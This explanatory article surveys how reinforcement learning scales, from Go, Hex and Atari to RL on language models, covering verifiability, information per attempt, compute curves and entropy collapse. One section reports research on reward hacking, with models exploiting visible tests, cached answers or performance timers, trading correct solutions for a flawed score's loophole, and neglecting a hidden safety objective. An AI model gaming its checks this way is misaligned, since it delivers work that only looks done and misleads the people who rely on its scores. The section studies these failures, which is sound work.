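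Elo measures how often one agent outscores another on the same level, but not by how much or whether the difference matters. Zheng and colleagues warn that a forecast in Elo may be of little use when the score itself has a practical meaning.

### When a smaller network overtook a larger one

Craftax departed from the usual pattern at small compute budgets. Zheng and colleagues found that the larger of two networks was better at 10^14 FLOP, the smaller at 3 × 10^14, and the larger again at 10^15.

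They trace this to how Craftax rewards players. On most levels, an agent has to defeat at least eight enemies before the way down opens. On the first level, the way down is always open, but it lies inside a mountain and is hard to reach. Agents first learned to fight, which is easier and also earns rewards. Later, they learned to reach the way down and stopped fighting, because they no longer needed to.

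An agent that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network to hold both. During the switch, the smaller network had the advantage because it needs less compute per step, so it gets more experience from the same total. The agents' success rates support this explanation, though Zheng and colleagues call it a conjecture. Up to 10^14 FLOP the agents rarely entered the dungeon, and at 3 × 10^14 they entered it more often while avoiding fights.

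It resembles a known problem called ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. An RL agent produces its own training data. Once it takes one rewarded behaviour more often, it gathers less experience of the others and so has less chance to improve at them. In pre-training, the training texts stay the same whatever the model has learned.

Zheng and colleagues' Elo line starts at 10^15 FLOP, just after this disruption. A similar disruption could occur at a larger compute budget when agents face another choice between skills. Based on this case, the researchers argued that not every environment has a scaling law. They tested only A2C, and other algorithms might handle the switch better.

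### Montezuma's Revenge and NetHack

Agents in Craftax earned rewards early on, but in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past several hazards and collect a key before scoring any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so the policy has almost no reward to learn from. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN matched or beat a professional games tester at many Atari games but scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge.

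Better exploration eventually solved the problem. In 2018, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues at Uber announced Go-Explore, which stores promising situations, returns to them and explores from there. The first version returned to them by restoring saved game states, which is possible in a simulator but rarely in the real world. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 scored above the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge. Its training included extra rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

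NetHack, a dungeon game, has been harder. Each game has newly generated levels, a single death ends the attempt, and winning can take tens of thousands of moves. In a 2021 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, hand-written programs beat the entries based on neural networks, and no entry came close to finishing the game. The competition predates today's language-model agents, so it is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

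## Why are some tasks easier to train with reinforcement learning than others?

Go and Montezuma's Revenge both have a fast simulator and an exact score, but an agent that starts with random play learns almost nothing from Montezuma's Revenge. Go is easier to learn because one of two random players always wins, self-play keeps the opponent at the right level, the result arrives within a few hundred moves, and both players see the whole board. Most of the work people want from language models lacks at least one of these features, and a long research project lacks nearly all of them.

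### Cheap attempts and exact scores

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day training run generated 29 million games, or about eight per second. DeepMind could rely on simulated games because a program can simulate Go exactly, so a move that works in the simulator works just as well in a real match. When each attempt requires a laboratory experiment or a real customer, developers can't run millions of attempts, and a simulation may omit factors that determine the real outcome.

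A program also has to score every attempt. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task trainable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Packing 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five, because a program can compare any two packings by the size of the outer hexagon. By contrast, a new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it helps people takes years.

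People can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for a contest problem or a thorough set of tests for a program.

Wei's "verifier's law" states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei notes that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so few existing benchmarks can test the law. Montezuma's Revenge counts against strict proportionality, because its score is objective and instant, yet RL took years longer to solve it than other Atari games. AI did eventually solve it, which is consistent with Wei's weaker claim that solvable, easily verified tasks will be solved.

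Go's score also has the advantage of measuring the goal itself, which is winning, so a win counts however strangely the program plays. Most other scores only approximate what people want.

### How often a group of attempts teaches something

A common method for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The model learns nothing if all the results are the same. With pass rate p and G attempts, all succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a learning signal is

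1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The table gives this chance for groups of 16. The last column shows the average number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

| Pass rate | Groups of 16 that give a signal | Average attempts until results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 100 |
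| 10% | 81% | 10 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 90% | 81% | 10 |
| 99% | 15% | 100 |

Even among groups of attempts with mixed results, a model can learn more from some than from others. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible update grows with the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which peaks when half the attempts succeed. When one of 16 attempts succeeds, the largest possible update is about 48 per cent of what it is when eight succeed.

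As a model improves, more of its training problems become too easy. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system for language models, reports that the number of prompts the model answered correctly on every attempt rose throughout training. The system samples extra prompts and discards those on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and it reached the same performance faster with this filter. However, *Single-stream Policy Optimization* points out that researchers usually count only the learning steps, while the model may have gone through about five times as many sampling steps. Results can therefore look better when plotted against learning steps than against compute.

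Self-play avoids most of this waste. AlphaGo Zero won about half its games against a copy of itself throughout training. After 40 days of training, it would lose only about one game in 4,100 to AlphaGo Lee, according to the Elo formula. If it had kept training against AlphaGo Lee at that point and learned only from wins and losses, about 0.4 per cent of groups of 16 games would have included a loss.

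A language model gets its early successes from pre-training instead. If its pass rate on a type of task is too low, developers can first train it to imitate examples of similar work, a stage called mid-training. Raising the pass rate from 0.1 to 10 per cent makes a group of 16 attempts about 50 times as likely to give a training signal.

### Long horizons and hidden information

When a reward arrives after many actions, a simple update gives every action the same credit or blame, and it takes many attempts to average out the errors. This is why the agents in Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment needed more experience as the horizon grew.

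Hidden information also makes the results noisier. A Stratego player may make the same attack in the same visible position twice and win only once, because the defending piece's hidden rank was different. But Ataraxos's low training cost suggests that better methods can largely solve this problem, at least in Stratego.

### At most one bit per attempt

A bit is the amount of information in the toss of a fair coin. A pass-or-fail score can't carry more than that, and it carries less when the result is predictable. With pass rate p, each attempt supplies on average

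−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50 per cent, 0.47 at 10 per cent and 0.08 at 1 per cent, where nearly every attempt ends in the expected failure.

Ord builds on this limit in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pre-training, the model is shown the correct token at every position. Identifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits of new information per token for most of pre-training.

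In RL, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives one score. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt, based on the published length of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on contest mathematics. If the score carries one bit, the model gets 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For software tasks that take people an hour or more, he guesses that an attempt needs a million tokens, which would make it about 3 million times less. He summarizes the difference as 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training.

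Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1 that learned to reason through RL alone. The model trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt's score contained at most one bit, so the scores contained at most 5.3 million bits in total, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

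If RL adds so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. The lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. On mathematics problems, training even the smallest set worked as well as training the whole model. The experiments support the idea that RL needs little storage, but they don't show that the resulting improvement is small.

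### A few relevant bits can be enough

Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that a model can nearly always use the information that it succeeded or failed, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is of very little use.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school-level word problems. The model solved 91 per cent of the test problems after RL and 83 per cent after learning to imitate written solutions. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95 and 84 per cent. RL provided at most 90,000 bits of feedback, from four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, and the model needed only the 208 bits in its 13 trained parameters to use it.

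The gain over the untrained model is less certain, because Morris and colleagues give that model's score as 76 per cent in one place and 88.2 per cent in another, the second figure taken from a different team's evaluation. But the gap between RL and imitation doesn't depend on that baseline.

They suggest that when many attempts are compared, the features that lead to correct answers correlate with the reward, while accidents of wording vary independently of it and average out. A model that imitates a written solution has no such comparison, so it learns to reproduce the wording as well as the reasoning.

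Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post he describes as speculative. He says he used to agree with Ord's reasoning but found it hard to reconcile with how quickly RL improves language models, sometimes within ten training steps. He argues that pre-training supplies far more bits of information than RL, but most of them are about predicting text and only incidentally help with any particular task.

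Ten steps is less impressive than it sounds because, at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch size, it takes 5,120 attempts, or about 51 million tokens if each attempt has 10,000 tokens. Millidge offers stronger evidence, though he cites no experiments for it. He says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation supplies a target for every token.

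Millidge still accepts the limit on information. He thinks RL can teach a skill that lies a few bits away from what the base model can do, but not something like language, which takes an enormous number of bits to learn from scratch. AlphaZero and the Atari agents had to learn everything from their rewards, which he thinks explains why they needed so much experience. Ord expects RL to make models much better at the tasks developers choose, but to bring less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came from pre-training. Both think RL can bring large gains on the trained tasks, but that these gains will be narrow.

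### Scores for parts of an attempt

Developers can also give the model more than one bit of information by awarding partial credit. If they score a program by how many of ten tests it passes, the score has eleven possible values and can carry up to about 3.5 bits. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits from partial credit, however finely the score is divided.

Another option is to score each step of the reasoning. This adds information only if the grader can tell a good step from a bad one before the final answer is known.

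A learned value estimate predicts the final result from an unfinished attempt. If the predicted chance of success falls from 60 to 20 per cent after one step, that step was probably a mistake, and training can discourage it without discouraging the rest. The estimate is learned from final results, so it adds no new information about the task, but it helps training use those results better by showing which steps affected them. Value estimates worked well in games, but Millidge says they perform poorly in RL on language models and simpler group comparisons work better.

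*RLP* (2025) gets a reward at every position in ordinary text. The model writes some reasoning before predicting the next token, and its reward is

log (probability of the actual token with the reasoning) − log (probability without it).

If the reasoning raises the probability the model gives to the text that comes next from 20 to 40 per cent, the reward is log 2, or one bit. This reward needs no answer key, but it favours better prediction of text, which Millidge argues is only loosely related to success at a particular task.

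AlphaGo Zero had a much better source of detailed feedback, because its search produced a target for every move. Each target, counted like a token as one choice among up to 362 moves, carries at most 8.5 bits, so a 200-move game supplies up to 1,700 bits instead of 1. But the search runs about 1,600 network evaluations per move, so the maximum per evaluation is only about 0.005 bits. A program that played without search and learned only who won would get the same amount, 1 bit from 200 evaluations. By this crude count, search adds no information per unit of compute. It helps because the information is about individual moves, so the program doesn't have to work out from many thousands of results which moves mattered.

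### When a higher score means worse work

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers of the score did not intend. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model trains for too long against an imperfect grader. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter model as the true score. They trained smaller graders to imitate those preferences, then used RL to train a model to score higher with these graders. The true score rose at first and later fell, even as the grader's score kept rising.

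For RL, the true score followed

R = d × (α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far. In these runs, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the formula holds that far, training for 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point wipes out the whole gain.

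Larger graders and more preference data raised the true score a model could reach. The common precaution of penalizing a model for moving away from the original model did no better than stopping training early.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect this limit to the amount of data behind the grader. In their theoretical model, the true gain can't exceed

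σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence that training allows, M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among responses, and p is the chance that any given response is relevant to the prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More comparisons can, but slowly. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 38 per cent.

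This is a strict ceiling, because only a better grader can raise it. Aouad and colleagues found that a curve of this form fitted their experiments well. The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the humans. However, they picked or reweighted existing responses instead of running RL. Their theory also assumes that the quality of one response can't be used to predict the quality of another, so a grader that generalises well might do better.

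Programs that check answers exactly can have loopholes too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found leading models taking advantage of such loopholes, for example by exploiting visible tests, using cached answers or manipulating the timer that measured performance. One of the models was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

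The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same RL training. On the same tool-use tasks, R1-Zero exploited loopholes in 13.9 per cent of cases and V3 in 0.6 per cent. This suggests that RL increased reward hacking in this family of models. *EvalSafetyGap* does not conclude from such comparisons that hacking generally increases with scale.

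*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight models on a flawed score and used a true score only to monitor them. Two of the models learned to exploit the flaw. After preliminary training that primed them to exploit it, most of the larger models learned to do so, and Llama 3.1 8B was the only exception among those with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some models began exploiting the flaw when their true score stopped rising, and others gave up correct solutions they had already been producing.

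A model can't receive a reward for a hack it never tries. But if it tries a hack in 1 per cent of its attempts, 15 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one, and on a problem that the model can't solve honestly, only the hacks will score. Priming makes those first hacks more common, and longer training gives the model more chances to find a rare one.

More RL doesn't make up for a score that omits part of the goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested frontier models in small grid worlds where the visible reward omitted a safety objective. Even without training on the task, the models earned high visible rewards and did poorly on the hidden objective, and RL did not fix the problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, true performance fell as RL compute grew. The recent results show that capable models exploit imperfect scores, but they don't establish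 that the same decline occurs in frontier models.

### Writing and research judgement

No program can check whether an essay is good. Wei adds that even checking its facts can take longer than writing it. Developers therefore score essays with a model that imitates human preferences, or with one that grades them against a rubric, a list of specific criteria. A rubric with ten yes-or-no questions can supply up to ten bits of information per essay, instead of the one bit from a pass-or-fail grade. But it covers only the criteria its designers thought of, so the model being trained can satisfy every item and still write a poor essay.

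A grader of this kind has to distinguish between attempts. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which applies RL to writing, calls the filter DAPO's most important new feature. If a grader approves every competent essay, the filter discards the prompt and the model stops learning from it, even if some of the essays are much better than others.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, model graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and optimising against them brought little true improvement. With more data, graders of every size improved, and training against them produced real gains before the true score began to fall. An imperfect grader can therefore be useful if developers know when to stop training. Gao and colleagues could see the true score, but developers training a model to write essays would need fresh human judgements to find the turning point.

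Research judgement is even harder to train, because whether a plan was good becomes clear only after somebody runs the experiments, possibly months later. A grader can mark the plan immediately, but it can only judge how promising the plan looks. Waiting for the results gives a more accurate score but makes the horizon much longer.

### When each score takes hours

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at problems during training. If the tasks had been long enough to need a million tokens per attempt, the model would have had to generate 5.3 trillion tokens, about half as many as Ord estimates for all of GPT-4's pre-training. If each of the 10,400 training steps had also had to wait an hour for its attempts to finish, training would have taken about 14 months, however many computers ran the attempts in parallel.

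Developers can shorten the wait by updating the model while older attempts are still running. The model then learns from attempts made by an earlier version of itself, which slowed learning noticeably in OpenAI's Dota 2 experiments. Millidge says that RL on language models is especially sensitive to this, and that even moderately outdated attempts can make performance level off or destabilize training.

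Long tasks could also make the returns to compute shrink as training goes on. If every token of RL supplied the same small amount of information, each level of performance would take more compute to reach than in pre-training, but tenfold compute would still bring ten times as much information. When models move on to longer tasks and still receive one score at the end, the information per token falls, so tenfold compute brings less than ten times as much. Ord considers the poor returns he estimates for RL consistent with its low information per token, but that low amount doesn't by itself show that the returns will keep shrinking.

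Training on shorter tasks gives more scores for the same compute, but Ord points out that a model may already be good at them, in which case it learns little from each score. The same problem makes it harder to train a model to be very reliable. Many practical uses need success rates above 99 per cent, and at 99 per cent a model has to make about 100 attempts at a task to get both a success and a failure to compare. If each attempt takes an hour, one comparison takes about 100 hours of running time.

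## How does a language model's performance rise with reinforcement-learning compute?

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, so researchers can run RL on such problems for long enough to measure how much performance improves with compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In their runs, the share of problems a model solved rose along an S-curve as compute increased, and levelled off well below 100 per cent. Where it levelled off depended on the model and on how they trained it.

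### One training step

Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO, the group-based method described earlier. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts in all.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.
3. For each problem, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Researchers call the result the attempt's advantage.
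4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Larger advantages bring larger changes.
5. The updated model writes the next batch.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes more strongly.

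The algorithm limits the fourth step so that a single batch doesn't change the model too much. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated model by the probability under the model that wrote the attempt. In the usual GRPO settings, it stops pushing a token's probability up once this ratio passes 1.2. This also limits how quickly rare choices can become common.

Most of the compute goes into writing attempts. In the 80-GPU runs, 64 GPUs generated text and only 16 updated the model.

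### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 of the problems out of training and measured the model's average pass rate on them every 100 steps. The pass rate R after C GPU-hours of RL followed

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula applies to one fixed model and one fixed set of training problems. The fits usually leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the problems, during which the pass rate climbs quickly and almost in a straight line.

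The steepness B determines how much compute separates the start of the climb from the end. The model has made 10 per cent of its gain when (C_mid / C)^B equals 9, and 90 per cent when it equals 1/9. The ratio between the two amounts of compute is therefore

9^(1/B) × 9^(1/B) = 81^(1/B).

The model needs 9 times as much compute to get from 10 to 90 per cent of its gain when B = 2, and 81 times as much when B = 1.

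Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 30 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent, with C_mid = 2,500 GPU-hours and B = 2. It reaches 33 per cent after about 830 GPU-hours and 57 per cent after 7,500. Another ninefold increase, to 67,500 GPU-hours, adds less than 3 percentage points.

### Predicting the 100,000 GPU-hour run

In their largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half and used it to predict the second. The predicted curve, with a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, closely matched the measured pass rates.

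This test was easier than it may sound. According to the fitted values (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model made 93 per cent of its total gain in the first 50,000 GPU-hours and only about 5 per cent in the next 50,000. The prediction therefore covered a rise of at most 3 percentage points. If the curve continues to hold, extending training to a million GPU-hours would add at most another 1.4 points.

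The forecast depends heavily on the formula used. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 100 per cent, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 74 per cent. The saturating curve gave 64.5 per cent in both cases, and the real pass rate levelled off near 65 per cent. The power law predicted the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, where the levelling off was already visible.

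They also trained a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training correctly predicted its pass rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours. Scout exceeded the smaller model's result with one sixth of the RL compute, although this comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train the larger model.

### What raised the ceiling

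Several choices changed the level at which performance flattened. The table shows the fitted values for some of the larger runs. The last column is calculated from the other values.

| Setting | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | GPU-hours for half the gain (C_mid) | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, 14,000-token answers, batch of 768 | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
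| Batch of 512 | 60.5% | 1.77 | 2,800 | 9,800 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,900 | 40,000 |
| Answers of about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,300 | 36,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,200 | 16,000 |
| Training on mathematics and code, tested on code | 61.5% | 1.09 | 1,700 | 13,000 |

Three identical runs had slightly different ceilings, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 2 percentage points as noise. The larger batch, the longer answers and the larger model each raised the ceiling by at least 2 points.

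Longer answers and larger batches also slowed the early gains. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 90 per cent of its total gain, while the run with longer answers had made 34 per cent. A team comparing the two at that point would have chosen the standard run, which had the lower ceiling.

Numerical precision had a surprisingly large effect. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these discrepancies affect the ratio used in the fourth step. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent.

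The loss, the formula that turns advantages into updates, also affected the performance ceiling. With the DAPO loss, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing once its ratio passes the upper limit, whereas with CISPO it keeps contributing with a capped weight. CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO. A third loss, GSPO, which calculates one ratio for the whole attempt, also reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, but some of its runs collapsed partway through.

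Other choices, such as how the algorithm rescales the advantages and how it averages over long and short attempts, mostly affected speed. Sending each update to the text-generating GPUs immediately, even in the middle of an attempt, saved a lot of compute by reducing idle time. But dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time also raised the ceiling in an early test.

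Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceiling hardly changed in any run, even when they went back to the DAPO loss or the less precise arithmetic. Several of the choices probably prevent the same kind of instability, so removing one has little effect while the others remain. However, the more precise arithmetic still improved Scout's performance.

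These experiments show that a flat curve may result from a flaw in the training software. All these ceilings also depend on the test problems and would be lower on a harder set. With smaller batches, performance on separate contest problems stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

### How the curve compares with the Elo law

The saturating curve has the same mathematical form as the Elo law from board games. Khatri and colleagues rearrange their formula to compare the speed of different recipes, but they don't connect it with Elo. The comparison here follows from the two formulas and is not an experimental result.

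From the formula for R, the gain so far and the gain still to come are

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

and

A − R = (A − R₀) × (C_mid / C)^B / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Dividing the first by the second leaves

(R − R₀) / (A − R) = (C / C_mid)^B,

and taking logarithms gives

log10[(R − R₀) / (A − R)] = B × (log10 C − log10 C_mid).

The left side is therefore a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with slope B.

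For a player with expected score p against a fixed opponent, the Elo formula says that log10[p / (1 − p)] equals the rating difference divided by 400. If the player gains c Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, then

log10[p / (1 − p)] = (c / 400) × (log10 C − log10 C_even),

where C_even is the compute at which the two players are equally strong. This is the language-model formula with R₀ = 0, A = 1 and B = c/400.

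A steady Elo gain also looks like an S-curve when plotted as a win rate against one opponent, so an S-curve alone is not evidence that language models and game programs learn differently. Their ceilings do differ. A game program's win rate against a weaker, fixed opponent can approach 100 per cent, while the language model's pass rate approached 64.5 per cent. If the fitted curve is right, more than a third of the model's attempts would still fail however long that run continued.

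The low ceiling doesn't come from slow learning, since a slope of B = 1.70 would correspond to 680 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with about 500 in Hex. The slopes are only loosely comparable, because the language model's compute excludes pre-training and B describes progress towards the model's own ceiling. In the video game CoinRun, where agents learned from scratch, the ratio of successes to failures also grew as a power of compute, which matches the formula with A = 1.

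The Elo laws also describe the compute frontier, which is the best performance any model reaches with a given amount of compute, while Khatri and colleagues' curve follows a single model. Single Hex networks levelled off too. The closest equivalent frontier for language models would combine the best results from many models, each with its own ceiling. Scout's higher ceiling suggests that this frontier would rise, but two models are too few to show its shape.

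### How far ahead the curves can predict

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the saturating curve with a log-linear one. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

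Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas fitted about equally well, as different curve shapes often do over a short range. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear formula, while the other model's performance began to level off, so the formula increasingly overestimated it. Predictions remained reliable up to about twice the compute for mathematics benchmarks and average scores, but were less reliable for individual coding and planning benchmarks.

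The speed of improvement also depended on the training problems. Over the measured range, the fitted lines for AIME 2024, a set of 30 mathematics contest problems, rose by about 13 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute for the model trained only on mathematics and 22 points for the model also trained on coding problems.

The fitted ceilings were much less certain. For the model trained on both subjects, Cheng, Huang and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 48.5 per cent on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench when they measured compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0 per cent when they counted training steps. The model scored 36.7 per cent at step 200. For the mathematics-only model, the fitted ceiling on one mathematics benchmark was 100 per cent, the highest value the fit allowed. The researchers warn against treating these numbers as long-run limits.

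*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also reports that its data were too limited to estimate the ceiling well, because reaching the plateau in every run would have taken far more compute. It therefore uses a log-linear formula for the middle of the curve. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the saturating formula to self-play on theorem proving. Its fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1 per cent when the researchers left out parts of the data, but they note that nobody can observe the true ceiling.

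According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that training scores for its commercial model Muse Spark rose log-linearly with RL steps. As with OpenAI's o1 chart, the straight line could be the middle of an S-curve, so it doesn't show whether the trend would continue.

### Deriving the curve from the update rule

The formulas so far describe measured results but don't explain them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose that RL improves performance by changing how often a model uses each of the strategies it already has. In a simplified case with one training problem, they prove that both the log-linear and the saturating formula approximate the resulting improvement, but only over a limited range of compute. The proof therefore doesn't justify extrapolating either formula far beyond the data.

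Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, start from the update rule and treat the model's average reward like a weight on a spring that settles at a plateau. Training algorithms usually carry part of each update over into the next, which gives the weight inertia, so the reward rises slowly at first. In the version they fitted to experiments, the reward after t training steps is

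R(t) = R_∞ − (R_∞ − R₀) × (1 + ωt) × e^(−ωt),

where R_∞ is the plateau and ω sets the speed. They tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which they trained on school-level word problems. The curve accounted for at least 91 per cent of the variation in training reward.

Based on earlier theoretical work, Ghosh and colleagues assume that the reward has a single stable resting point below 100 per cent. A good fit therefore does not establish that a plateau is unavoidable. Their derivation explains how a model approaches a plateau, but not what determines the plateau's level.

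Their curve also approaches the plateau faster than Khatri and colleagues' does. Going from 90 to 99 per cent of the total gain takes 1.7 times as many steps under the spring formula, and 3.3 times as much compute under the saturating formula with B = 2. The last few percentage points of gain in a long run could help tell the two formulas apart, but they are also the hardest to distinguish from noise.

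The theory also predicts that the number of attempts per problem changes the noise in the results but not the average curve. The training results roughly agreed, since groups of 4 and 16 attempts followed similar curves. With groups of 4, two of the language models improved faster on the training problems than on held-out ones. Groups of 16 narrowed that gap, a benefit the theory doesn't cover.

### More attempts per problem

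The size of the group matters more in longer runs. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to work out how to divide a compute budget. They measured compute as the total number of attempts:

attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates.

With a fixed compute budget, more attempts per problem leave room for fewer updates to the model. In experiments with between 8 and 2,048 attempts per problem, models trained with fewer attempts improved quickly but levelled off early, and those trained with more attempts then overtook them.

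On problems that the original model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time, the best group size rose with the budget until it reached 512. Larger groups, up to 2,048, brought no further improvement. On problems that the model solved at most 6 per cent of the time, the best group size stopped rising much earlier, and groups of 512 gave worse final results. Large groups use many attempts on problems the model never solves, which leaves less compute for repeated updates on the problems it can sometimes solve.

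Cheng, Xie and colleagues think that larger groups help partly because updates for one problem can make the model worse at another. Even in the easier set, the model ended training with a pass rate near zero on some problems. With larger groups, the gains were spread more evenly across problems.

The pattern resembles the one in Hex, with group size in place of network size. The frontier across all group sizes also flattened eventually. Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that it must flatten when the base model and training problems stay the same, because more attempts can't make up for what the model can't learn from those problems. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the frontier stopped rising at groups of 256, and larger groups led to overfitting.

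Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem between 8 and 32 and found almost no effect. But they covered a much narrower range and kept the total batch size fixed, so more attempts per problem meant fewer problems per batch.

### Lost randomness and the ceiling

A model may also stop improving because RL has made it too predictable. Researchers measure predictability by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

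H = −Σ p × ln p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 50 per cent, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99 per cent and the other 1 per cent, it is 0.06.

RL tends to lower entropy because it makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely, which leaves less probability for the alternatives. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), tokens with positive advantages cause most of the drop in entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. A model with such low entropy may try the same wrong approach in all 16 attempts at a hard problem and learn nothing from them.

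In a 2025 paper on the entropy of reasoning models, Cui and colleagues linked this loss to the ceiling. According to *R^3* (2026), they found that entropy collapses early in training, which limits exploration and makes performance level off too soon.

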